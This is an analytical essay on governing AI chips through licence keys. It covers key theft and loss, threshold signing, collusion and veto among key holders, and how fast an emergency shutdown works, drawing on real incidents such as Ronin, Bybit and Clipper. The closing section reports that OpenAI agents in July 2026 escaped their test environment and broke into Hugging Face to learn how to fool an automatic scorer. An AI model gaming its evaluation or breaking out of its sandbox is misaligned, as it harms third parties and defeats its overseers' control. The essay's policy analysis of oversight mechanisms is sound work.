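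Some public money is available for the components. The European Union invited grant proposals on tamper-resistant chips and hidden backdoors in supply chains, according to Island.is' *Applications open for Horizon Europe cybersecurity grants* (2026), a notice on the Icelandic government's website. Applications closed on 15 September 2026, so the winning projects have probably not started.

Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks out of reach. OpenTitan took seven years to reach its first product, even though it had Google's support and did not involve cooling or enclosing a GPU. At that pace, a guarantee processor started in January 2027 would reach customers in early 2034, between Ansari's pessimistic and optimistic dates for when chips will stop providing leverage. Reusing OpenTitan's circuits should save time on the processor, but no comparable public design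 exists for the GPU's enclosure.

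## Theft, loss and misuse of the keys

Whoever has the right keys can control a chip, even one that has passed every inspection. If something goes wrong with a key, the consequences depend on which key it is and whether a thief has copied it or it has been lost.

### What each failure does to the chips

A thief who copies the licence authority's signing key can produce valid licences for any chip that accepts that key. Smuggled chips and chips that a regulator has decided to stop can then keep running. Honest owners notice nothing, because the authority still has the key and keeps renewing their licences. The thief gains little power to stop other people's chips, since a chip stops when it lacks a signed licence and the key can only be used to sign more of them.

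The firmware version of licensing is an exception, because its chips reject any licence numbered lower than one they have already used. A thief who installed a licence with the highest possible number on somebody else's chip would leave that chip unable to accept any later licence. The firmware could prevent this by rejecting large jumps in the numbering.

If an attack or accident destroys every copy of the licence key, nobody can sign new licences. In Petrie's off-switch design, the chips would work until their allowances ran out, probably within days, and then stop permanently, because the matching public key is part of the circuit. An attacker who owns few AI chips might prefer destroying the key to stealing it. In the firmware version, the chip maker could send out an update with a new public key.

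Theft of the maker's firmware signing key is more dangerous, because it may allow both kinds of harm. If the licence check is in firmware, the thief can sign a version that skips the check or one that rejects every licence. Petrie's security blocks would still require a genuine licence, but a small processor running firmware would probably carry licences to them, so malicious firmware could stop the chip by discarding the licences. The thief would also have to get the firmware onto the chip. A smuggler would install it willingly, but a hospital's chips would get it only if somebody tricked the hospital or broke into its servers. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, points out that an attacker may not need the key, because a bribed employee could hide a backdoor in a release that the company then signs.

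### Remedies that work against each other

The off-switch paper lists remedies for three threats outside the chip.

| Threat | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Somebody destroys the licence keys | Encrypted backups in several places, hardware security modules, guarded buildings |
| Somebody steals the licence keys | Several parties who must sign together, hardware security modules, guarded buildings, a different key for each batch of chips |
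| Somebody cuts the connection to the authority | Licences that last for days, satellite links, storage devices carried by hand |

A severed connection is less serious than theft or destruction of the keys, because the chips restart once licences reach them again. Backups protect against destruction, but each one is another copy that somebody could steal.

Hardware security modules make a key very hard to copy. But a licence key has to sign thousands of licences a second, so its module must be connected to a server that sends it requests. An intruder who controlled that server could get licences signed without ever seeing the key. Each valid licence adds to a block's allowance, so unless the designers capped the allowance, one night's access might give a smuggled chip enough for months of computing. The chip would lose that allowance if its power failed.

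A different key for each batch limits the damage from any one theft but gives thieves more targets. Suppose a million chips are divided into 20 batches with a key each, and each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen. The chance that thieves get at least one key is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, but each theft unlocks only 50,000 chips. On average, thieves unlock 5% of the chips, the same as if one key with a 5% chance of theft covered them all. Separate keys mainly prevent a single theft or loss from affecting every chip. They are also harder to combine with Petrie's decision to print the public key as part of the circuit, because the factory would need a slightly different printing pattern for each batch.

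### Why a stolen key is hard to replace

Organisations normally limit the harm from key theft through key rotation, which means periodically introducing a new key and updating every device to reject the old one. This works when the devices' owners want to keep the thief out, but the owner of a smuggled chip benefits from the stolen key and so has a reason to keep the chip accepting it.

Petrie's blocks cannot reject an old key, because nobody can rewrite a number printed in silicon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that engineers usually can't fix security flaws in hardware after manufacture either, although they can fix some flaws in firmware. The regulator's only complete remedy for a stolen key would be to replace every chip that accepts it.

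If licensing is enforced in firmware, a smuggler with an unlimited supply of forged licences has no reason to install an update that replaces the public key. FlexHEG's compulsory updates would deal with this better, because a chip with old firmware would stop working when that firmware expired, unless whoever stole the licensing key also had enough keys to approve an extension.

Designers could build several public keys into a chip, along with a fuse that permanently disables one of them. Nvidia's H100 documentation mentions key revocation for firmware, so the idea has precedent. But the owner can keep the command to blow the fuse from reaching the chip. Some kinds of fuse also need a high voltage from outside the circuit block, and Petrie notes that an attacker may be able to disable that supply.

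Another approach would be to print only a master public key into the chip. The authority could keep the master signing key in a vault and take it out a few times a year to approve a temporary key, which would sign the daily licences. The internet's root key is managed in much this way. If thieves stole a temporary key, the authority would approve a new one. However, the chip would still need to detect that the old approval had lapsed, and Petrie's blocks have no clock, so the thief could present the old approval indefinitely.

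### What splitting the key achieves

Splitting the key among several holders reduces the risk of both theft and loss, but how much it reduces each depends on the threshold. Assume that thieves steal each holder's share with probability *p*, and that one theft makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that they get at least *k* of *n* shares is:

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

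In a 3-of-5 scheme, a thief needs at least three of the five shares to use the key. If each share independently has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that exactly three are stolen is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three shares from five. Adding the chances of four and five thefts brings the total to 0.116%.

The same formula covers loss. A 3-of-5 scheme fails after three losses and a 3-of-3 scheme after one.

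| Scheme | Thieves get enough shares to sign | Too few shares are left to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Single key | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |

The 5% figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often holders of such keys would lose them. The comparison between schemes matters more. A 3-of-3 rule is about 400 times less likely than a single key to fail through theft, but almost three times as likely to fail through loss, and in Petrie's design that failure would be permanent.

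In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, locked itself out of the result of its own online election. Three trustees each had a share of the key, and decrypting the result required all three shares, but one trustee lost his. According to Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, the society had to annul the election and hold it again under a 2-of-3 rule. heise online's *WTF* suggests that the society had regarded collusion between trustees as a much greater risk than locking itself out. The society could ask its members to vote again, but if a lost key left a million chips locked, their owners would have to buy new ones.

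Threshold signing also allows a form of rotation even when the public key is fixed. The holders can replace all their shares with new shares of the same key, as they would when the group's membership changes, and destroy the old ones. A thief who had stolen two of five shares would then have to start again. If the 5% is an annual figure and the holders replace their shares every month, the yearly chance that a thief gets three matching shares falls from 0.12% to about 0.001%. This assumes that the thief loses access between months, because an intruder still inside a holder's computer would copy the new share.

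Splitting the licence key does little to stop thieves if they have an easier target. If the licence check is in firmware and the maker has a single firmware key with the same 5% risk, thieves have a 5.1% chance of being able to unlock the chips, even if five governments have split the licence key.

### Ronin: nine keys that were not independent

The figures in the table assume that one theft doesn't make another more likely. That assumption failed badly in March 2022, when attackers stole cryptocurrency from Ronin, a blockchain built by the games company Sky Mavis. Users moved cryptocurrency in and out of Ronin through a system called a bridge. Nine computers, called validators, each had a signing key, and signatures from any five could release money. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) reports that the attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar,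 in two transactions.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Attackers deceived one employee and used that person's access to reach all four keys, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. The fifth signature came from a validator belonging to Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to cope with heavy demand. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so whoever controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still get Axie DAO's signature.

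If thieves had a separate 5% chance of stealing each key, they would get five of the nine about once in 30,000 tries. With four keys in one company, they would need to attack the company successfully and steal any one of the other five keys, which would happen about once in 90 tries. With the forgotten permission in place, a successful attack on the company was enough, so the chance was 1 in 20, even though the bridge still had nine keys and a threshold of five.

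Ronin had set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind or stopped working. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which made theft harder but meant that any two missing validators could halt withdrawals. On the 5% assumption, the chance of at least two losses among nine holders is about 7%. Ronin then began adding validators, going from nine to 11, with a long-term goal of more than 100. New holders help most when they use different staff, buildings and software, which a licence authority could require. The authority would also have to check from time to time that no holder had quietly let another sign for it.

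Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. A licence authority might never get such a warning, because forged licences take nothing from its accounts. The only sign of them is a chip that keeps running after its permission should have lapsed, possibly in a building that no inspector knows about.

### Bybit: signers who approved the wrong thing

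Thieves can also get valid signatures without stealing a key. On or about 21 February 2025, North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Several Bybit officials had to approve each transfer from the wallet involved, using software from the supplier Safe.

The attackers had compromised a computer belonging to one of Safe's developers. They used it to change the web page on which Bybit's officials reviewed transactions, according to an analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. But the transaction the officials signed gave the attackers control of the wallet, according to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last,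 and CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports his account that every signer had seen the same false screen.

The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes the software, said outside researchers had found no flaw in the contracts that counted the signatures. The threshold worked as designed but gave no protection, because all the signers relied on one supplier to tell them what they were signing. Adding more signers who relied on that supplier would not have helped.

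Nobody could check the licence requests from Petrie's blocks manually, so the key holders would depend entirely on software to distinguish legitimate users from smugglers. They could reduce the risk of signing a smuggler's request by writing that software separately, keeping their own lists of approved chips, and refusing to sign if their lists disagreed. Updates to a FlexHEG's rules are easier to protect, since each approver can reproduce the build before signing.

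### Keys stolen from large vendors

Large companies with experienced security staff lose keys as well. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, describes how the group forged tokens with the key. Tokens are digital passes that identify a logged-in user to a mail server.

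Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It changed such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No system warned staff that an old key was still active. A licence authority would also be tempted to postpone a risky key change, since a mistake could stop hospital systems as well as email.

The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it open business and government accounts too. Using separate keys limits the damage only if the software that checks them enforces the separation. Petrie's blocks would be less vulnerable to this kind of flaw, because a chip from one batch would not contain another batch's public key.

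The US State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, using detailed logs that it paid Microsoft extra for. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June and almost immediately saw the group trying other ways in. Microsoft could invalidate the key because its own servers checked the tokens, whereas with a stolen chip licence key, the check happens inside the thief's chip.

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, but it still didn't know how or when the group had got the key when the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in March 2024. The company had published a probable cause in September 2023 but later admitted having no evidence for it. A licence authority that didn't know how its key had been stolen could not be sure that the next one was any safer.

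In February 2022, intruders stole employees' credentials and some proprietary information from Nvidia, the company said (Cybersecurity Dive, 2022). Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security and attack PCs* reports that the group responsible, Lapsus$, threatened to publish what it had stolen unless Nvidia removed the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its RTX 30 graphics cards. Petrie cites those limits as the precedent for a firmware licence check, and the threat shows that criminals may demand the removal of such restrictions.

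The leaked files included two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers and other Windows programs, not the firmware inside its chips. One had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*, but criminals still used them to make malicious software look as if it came from Nvidia. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows normally rejects expired certificates but applies looser rules to those issued before 29 July 2015, so the expiry dates did not prevent the misuse.

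## Collusion, capture and veto among key holders

The holders of a licence key can misuse it without anyone stealing it. A threshold scheme only counts signatures, so it can't detect whether five holders each decided independently or one government told all five what to do.

### Four allies among seven holders

Suppose seven countries each hold a share of the licence key, and four of them are military allies. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the allies can together license any chip without the other three. They can also block any licence by refusing to sign, because three shares aren't enough to produce one. If the allies act together, the other three countries can neither grant a licence nor block one.

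Under a 5-of-7 rule, the allies need a signature from outside their group, so they can no longer secretly exempt their own laboratories from a limit. But any three countries can now block a licence by refusing to sign (*n* − *t* + 1), so the allies can still stop anyone's chips, and so can the other three countries.

| Rule | Can the four allies authorise alone? | Can the four allies block? | Can the other three block? |
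|---|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5-of-7 | No, they need one more | Yes | Yes |
| 6-of-7 | No, they need two more | Yes, any two of them can | Yes, any two of them can |

Under a 5-of-7 rule, four allied countries would need to win over one of the other three. If each of those three had an independent 10% chance of giving in to bribes or threats, the allies would get their fifth signature about 27% of the time. Under a 6-of-7 rule they would need two of the three, and the chance would fall to 2.8%. But any two of the seven countries could then stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign.

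### Requiring signatures from both sides

A compound rule specifies who must sign as well as how many. *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons's paper for a 1989 cryptography conference, describes one for actions controlled by a treaty. Each nation would have its own control team, which might need two members to act together, as is required for American nuclear weapons. Neither team could substitute for the other.

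For AI chips, the rule might require two of three holders from each of two rival blocs. In the earlier example, where the key was 5, a designer could split the key into 9 and 7, which add up to 16, or 5 modulo 11. One bloc would share the 9 among its three holders using one line, and the other would share the 7 among its three using a separate line. Two holders from the first bloc could recover the 9 but would know nothing about the key.

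Under a plain 4-of-6 rule, one bloc's three holders need only one defector from the other side. On the same 10% assumption, they would find one 27% of the time. The compound rule requires two defectors, which lowers the chance to 2.8%.

The compound rule, however, makes deadlock more likely. Blocking a licence takes three refusals under the 4-of-6 rule, but two from the same bloc are enough under the compound rule. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, the holders cannot issue a licence 0.22% of the time under the 4-of-6 rule and 1.4% of the time under the compound rule.

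Political disagreement is probably a bigger danger than absence. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could split its votes among several independent representatives but would have an incentive to make them vote together. If each bloc does that, the six holders act as two, and the compound rule works as a 2-of-2 rule under which either bloc can veto any decision.

### How holders lose their independence

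Holders collude when they knowingly and willingly agree to use their key shares for a purpose the scheme was meant to prevent. The best protection is to choose holders who would lose by colluding, such as rivals, and to make collusion hard to hide.

Capture happens when an outsider gains control of a key holder that still looks independent. The outsider might bribe its staff, get a loyal person appointed as its head, or break into its computers. Long fixed terms, background checks and separate technical systems help, but a holder that was independent when it joined may not stay independent.

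Compulsion is often legal and public, with a government ordering a holder within its reach to sign or refuse under threat of a fine or prison. A refusal is easier to compel than a signature because sanctions laws commonly forbid firms to provide services to listed people or companies, so a holder might break the law just by renewing a sanctioned company's licence. Forcing a holder to sign would probably take a special order, like the one the FBI sought against Apple.

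It is therefore better to count the governments that can give the holders orders than to count the holders themselves. Suppose the seven are the United States, France, India, two chip companies based in California, a United Nations agency in Geneva and a civil liberties group in Washington. The US government holds one share and has legal authority over three other holders. If it can make them refuse, it controls four shares, one more than it needs to block any licence under a 5-of-7 rule.

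### Who could hold a share

Researchers have left the choice of key holders fairly open. Petrie and colleagues say that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could set a FlexHEG's rules. Aarne and Petrie expect the main approvers to be powerful states, but think a few multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

| Possible holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
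|---|---|---|
| State | Can refuse another state's orders | May withhold its signature to win an unrelated dispute |
| National regulator | Has staff and records on chip owners | Usually follows its own government, so adds little to that state's share |
| Company | Can run a secure signing service day and night | May profit from the decision, and must obey its home government |
| International body | Answers to many countries | Depends on its member states for money and appointments |
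| Court | Hears both sides and gives reasons | Works slowly and applies one country's law |
| Civil group | Usually has no stake in chip sales or military rivalry | Has few means of resisting infiltration or pressure |

Courts and civil groups would be badly suited to signing thousands of licences a second, and would be more useful helping to decide which chips are excluded. States probably have to be included, because an agreement that limits their own laboratories needs their consent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes multiparty control over the start of large training runs and describes this as "akin to distributing a veto".

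### The Clipper chip: two holders, one government

In the 1990s the US government tried splitting keys between two holders. Its Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls, and each chip had its own 80-bit key that would let investigators decrypt its calls during a wiretap. The government split each key into two parts, and one part alone was no help in decrypting a call. In February 1994, the Department of Justice (1994) named NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division as the "escrow agents" who would each keep one part.

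To obtain both parts of a chip's key, an agency had to certify in writing that it was carrying out a lawful wiretap, state the wiretap's legal basis and duration, and give the chip's serial number. A lawyer on the investigation also had to vouch for it. Requiring both parts, a 2-of-2 rule, protected against a thief or a corrupt clerk in one of the offices. But both offices were in the executive branch, and the President could replace the head of either department.

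NIST's Escrowed Encryption Standard defined escrow as handing something to "a third person" until a condition is met, but the government that wanted the keys was also the third person. Some public commenters objected to this, and NIST replied that the choice of escrow agents was a policy question, separate from the technical standard. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) acknowledges that nearly all of the 298 comments from industry and individuals opposed the plan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of them, so they are better evidence of an organised campaign than of public opinion.

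By June 1994, officials were considering escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments, according to NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994). NIST also told the senators that the most likely foreign government buyers were countries that had little technical expertise and did not see the United States as a primary threat. Operating licences for AI chips signed only by American agencies would probably appeal to a similarly narrow group.

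The comparison with Clipper fails when a holder refuses to cooperate. If the Treasury had refused to release its part of a Clipper key, the calls would have stayed private and the telephone would have kept working. If a holder with a veto refuses to sign an operating licence, the chip stops working. Adding a second licence holder can therefore harm the chip's owner as well as protect them, a risk that a second key holder did not pose to Clipper users.

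### Swift: joint oversight without joint control

Swift is a cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, many of them for cross-border payments. Central banks from the G10, a group of wealthy economies, have overseen it since 1998. The National Bank of Belgium (2024), the lead overseer, lists the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of Japan and the Swiss National Bank among the others. These central banks share oversight of Swift, but they don't decide which banks may connect.

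Swift says it has no authority over sanctions and must follow European Union law because it is incorporated in Belgium. In 2014 it refused to disconnect Russian or Israeli banks despite political pressure, according to PYMNTS's *SWIFT Says It “Has No Authority” To Unplug Russia Or Israel*. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU passed a regulation on 1 March 2022, and Swift disconnected seven Russian entities on 12 March (Swift, 2022). DLA Piper's *Explaining SWIFT and recent actions* notes that Swift did not publish the minutes of the board meeting at which it decided to comply.

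The Iranian case shows that a government can also compel a key holder in another country. Swift disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under EU sanctions and reconnected many of them in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. The United States then left that agreement and brought back its own sanctions, and the EU told European companies not to comply with them. In November 2018, after the US Treasury Secretary warned that Swift itself could face sanctions, Swift suspended some Iranian banks again. It called the step regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A key holder that depends on American customers or banks could face the same pressure wherever it is based.

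Any EU member state can also veto sanctions, because all 27 must approve them. In early 2026, Hungary and Slovakia held up a package, accusing Ukraine of delaying repairs to the Druzhba pipeline, which supplies them with Russian oil. Attack of the Fanboy's *Hungary and Slovakia blocked this EU sanctions package for months* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says the deadlock ended once the oil was flowing again. Hungary had also elected a new prime minister by then. The EU adopted the package on 23 April, two months after the planned date. Aarne and Petrie see some value in this kind of bargaining, because states that are behind in AI could use a veto to make the leaders slow down or share technology. But a state could just as easily withhold its signature on a chip licence over an unrelated dispute, such as one about oil or fishing rights.

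Russian banks have no such veto. In July 2026 the EU cut another 33 off from Swift, and an official said 94 were under full sanctions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU imposes sanctions on 33 Russian banks with SWIFT ban*. In November the European Commission proposed disconnecting about 60 more, which again requires unanimous approval.

Swift is a milder case than chip licensing for two reasons. Hungary's veto kept Russian banks connected, whereas a similar refusal to approve licences would have switched chips off. A disconnected bank can also use other channels, but a chip that needs a licence has no alternative. The Banque de France mentions Russian and Chinese alternatives to Swift, though they reach fewer banks.

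### The Security Council veto

The United Nations Security Council combines a voting threshold with a veto. It has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine votes in favor and none against from a permanent member. One permanent member can therefore block a decision by voting against it, and any seven members can block one by withholding their votes. An abstention by a permanent member doesn't count as a veto.

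Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto its resolutions, which keeps the Council from acting against any of them, even one that has started a war. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, 11 members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion, and Russia vetoed it. The five can also veto any change to the UN Charter, so nobody can remove their privilege without their consent. The founding key holders of a chip governance mechanism could write the same protection into its rules.

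A veto normally preserves the existing situation, but the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme allowed a veto to restore sanctions. The resolution lifted UN sanctions, but they would return 30 days after a party to the agreement complained of serious violations unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. Russia and China opposed the return of sanctions, but a resolution to keep them lifted needed nine votes and got four. The sanctions came back in September, although Russia and China dispute that this was lawful.

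Operating licences work like the Iran rule, because holders who want a shutdown only have to do nothing.

The comparison with the UN Security Council is weaker on enforcement. The Council relies on governments to carry out its decisions, and some delay or ignore them, whereas a licensed chip stops automatically when its license expires. Council members also vote in public and usually explain their votes, which holders of a shared key need not do.

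### Who signed and who refused

Suppose investigators find a secret laboratory with a valid licence under a 5-of-7 rule. If the holders used FROST, the licence proves only that at least five key shares were used to sign it, and every holder can deny taking part. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call such schemes private. In an accountable scheme, the signature identifies everyone who signed, and one group can't frame another. The simplest accountable scheme has each holder sign separately.

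However, a key holder that defies its own government by renewing a newspaper's licence is safer if that government can't tell who signed. Boneh and Komlo therefore propose a hybrid. The holders produce a signature that names them, encrypt it, and attach a proof that the encrypted signature is valid. Anyone can check the proof, but only someone with a secret tracing key can decrypt the names.

Whoever has the tracing key can identify disobedient holders or protect guilty ones, so control of that key is also a problem. Boneh and Komlo suggest that several parties could share it. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) criticises the original scheme for assuming that both the tracer and the party that combines the signatures are honest. Checking the attached proof would probably also need more circuitry than Petrie's small licence blocks contain, though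 a FlexHEG's guarantee processor might manage it.

Accountability doesn't have to weaken protection against theft. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, describes how the holders of an accountable key can still replace their shares without changing the public key.

Chips could also demand a public log entry for each licence, as engineers have proposed for firmware, which would help expose secret ones.

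A holder who refuses produces no signature, so none of these methods records the refusal. The holder can say that its server failed or that the request never arrived. A log of requests would help if every request had a deadline and the rules treated silence as a refusal that the holder had to explain. The explanation might still be false, and the chips would stop in the meantime.

### When rivals agree to exclude everyone else

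Aarne and Petrie count on disagreement among states to limit abuse. If every major state must approve a new rule, no state can use the rules to pursue its own political goals. For operating licences, they suggest a signature from any one major state could be enough. If the United States refused a licence to a hospital in Brazil, China could grant one.

Requiring consent from both rival blocs protects each from the other when they want different things, but it does not protect countries that hold no key. The United States and China might both prefer to keep Brazil, India and everyone else out of frontier AI. They could adopt a rule that allows large training runs only in their own approved data centres. Two of the three key holders from each bloc would sign it, and the log would show that everyone had followed the procedure.

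Some proposals written for safety reasons already contain measures that would work just as well to protect a coalition's lead in AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would have members of an agreement refuse, by default, to transfer AI chips or chip-making equipment to anyone outside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines export controls with a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires the coalition's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These measures make sense for safety, since a limit on training does little if chips can leave the system.

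The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated this way as Cold War rivals when they negotiated much of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits the other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members received promises of civilian nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. They chose to join, and a few countries refused. By contrast, a Brazilian company that buys a licensed chip would be bound by its rules even if Brazil had never agreed to them.

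The rivals might not stay united, because each could win customers and allies by helping the countries that the other excludes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the difficulty of protecting a shared export-control list against a member that later breaks the agreement. If any one state's licence is enough, a single defector could license the Brazilian hospital. But that state could just as easily license its own secret laboratory, so this arrangement protects outsiders only by weakening the limits on the major powers.

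Aarne and Petrie recommend that states limit the system to genuine threats to international security and write protections against abuse into their laws, or even their constitutions. However, the same states would decide what counts as a threat. Aarne and Petrie also suggest giving smaller states a shared seat. This would protect those states better if it came with a veto over new rules, so they could block any that excluded them. The major states would have to grant that veto and give up their power to exclude smaller states.

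## Speed and checks in an emergency shutdown

Giving outsiders a say in how a shared key is used takes time. The delay does little harm when the target is a smuggler, but it could do a lot if an AI system is breaking into other people's computers.

The time needed to stop chips has four parts: detection, decision, signing and effect. During detection, somebody notices the danger and works out which chips are involved. During decision, the people with authority agree to act. During signing, the key holders approve a stop order or set their computers to stop renewing licences. Effect lasts from then until the chips stop.

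### How long chips keep running

For chips that stop unless renewed, the last part depends on the length of the licence. Suppose every chip has a weekly licence and the expiry times are spread evenly over the week. When the key holders stop signing, one chip may have a minute left and another almost seven days. The average is 3.5 days, and the last chip stops after 7. If the licence period is *L*, the share of chips still running after a time *t* is:

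1 − *t*/*L*

Two days after the decision, 71% of the chips would still be working. With ten-minute licences, chips would stop after 5 minutes on average and 10 at most. These figures assume the chips run at full load, because Petrie's blocks count operations, not time.

If every licence expired at the same moment, as under Buterin's plan for weekly signatures, all the chips would stop together. The wait between the decision and the shutdown would range from a few minutes to a full week, depending on when in the week the decision was made.

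Ten-minute licences seem better for emergencies, but they also make chips stop when nobody wants them to. The table shows what would happen if the licence authority's servers failed for six hours and owners renewed only when a licence ran out.

| Licence period | Average time to stop | Longest time to stop | Chips stopped by a six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 3.6% |
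| One day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 25% |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | All |
| Ten minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | All |

Owners could protect their chips from outages shorter than 3.5 days by renewing a weekly licence whenever half of it was left. But every chip would then always have between 3.5 and 7 days left, so a deliberate shutdown would take 5.25 days on average to stop a chip.

If a licence issuer refuses to renew for hostile reasons, an honest owner has only the rest of the licence period to respond. In a few days, a hospital could move work to other machines, ask a judge for help or get its government to protest, but ten minutes is too short for any of this. Petrie's backup of carrying licences by hand would also be far too slow. Dalrymple's ten-minute rule updates have the same problem. Buyers already worry about being cut off. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half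 the problem' with national security* cites a Proton survey in which 74% of respondents feared losing access to services, though Proton has an interest in that finding because it sells European alternatives to American cloud services.

A designer could combine weekly licences with a separate signed stop order, rather than choose one licence period for every purpose. Chips whose operators cooperate would receive the order within seconds. An operator who blocked it could keep running the chips only until their licences expired. This suits the two main uses fairly well, because smuggling is rarely urgent, and a company that has lost control of its own AI system will usually want the order to arrive.

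### How many votes should stop the chips

Suppose five holders vote on stop orders, and each independently votes to stop wrongly in 2% of weeks, because of a mistake, a break-in or political pressure. If one vote is enough, the chance of a false stop in a given week is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, which is about five false stops a year. If three votes are needed, the chance is 0.0078% a week, or about one false stop in 250 years.

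Suppose a real emergency occurs, and each of the five holders has an independent 60% chance of recognising it and responding in time. If one vote is enough, the chips stop unless all five holders fail, so the chance of a shutdown is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If three votes are needed, the chance falls to 68%.

| Votes needed to stop | False stops | Chance of stopping in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 a year | 99% |
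| 2 of 5 | 1 in 5 years | 91% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 250 years | 68% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 24,000 years | 34% |

The 2% and 60% are illustrations, but the table helps show why people disagree about the threshold. Moving from three votes to two adds about one false stop every five years and raises the chance of stopping a real emergency by 23 percentage points. If real emergencies came once in ten years, the lower threshold would prevent one missed stop about every 43 years, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed stop did at least 8.5 times as much harm as a false one. People who think AI could kill millions will find that easy to accept, but people who expect emergencies to look like ordinary computer break-ins will not.

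With licences, unlike stop orders, a key holder who doesn't sign helps to stop the chips. If each of the three bodies in Buterin's plan wrongly refused to sign in 2% of weeks, they would halt the world's industrial AI hardware about three times a year. Officials would presumably be more careful given the consequences, but there is little room for error when any one body can stop everything.

The calculation also treats the holders' mistakes as independent. If all five relied on the same monitoring service, and it raised a convincing false alarm in 2% of weeks, they would stop the chips about once a year whether the rule required one vote or five. Nuclear forces had a similar false alarm in November 1979, when a training program simulating a Soviet missile attack appeared on live American warning screens. Officers checked the satellites and radars separately, found no missiles, and called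 off the alert within minutes. Holders of a stop key would also need separate sources of evidence and time to consult them.

Shared control is often modelled on the two-person rule for American nuclear weapons. Two officers in a missile launch centre must act together to launch, which protects against one who is disloyal or confused. They check that the order is genuine, but the President alone decides whether to launch. The rule adds only seconds because both officers are on duty in the same room. Five governments holding a stop key would have to make the decision together, across time zones, and each would need someone on duty with permission to act without waiting for a minister.

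### The intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on difficult hacking problems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and press accounts give the following dates.

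| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 July | Agents try to leave their test environment |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system attacked it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
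| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving that family of internal models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and stops one more version of the model |

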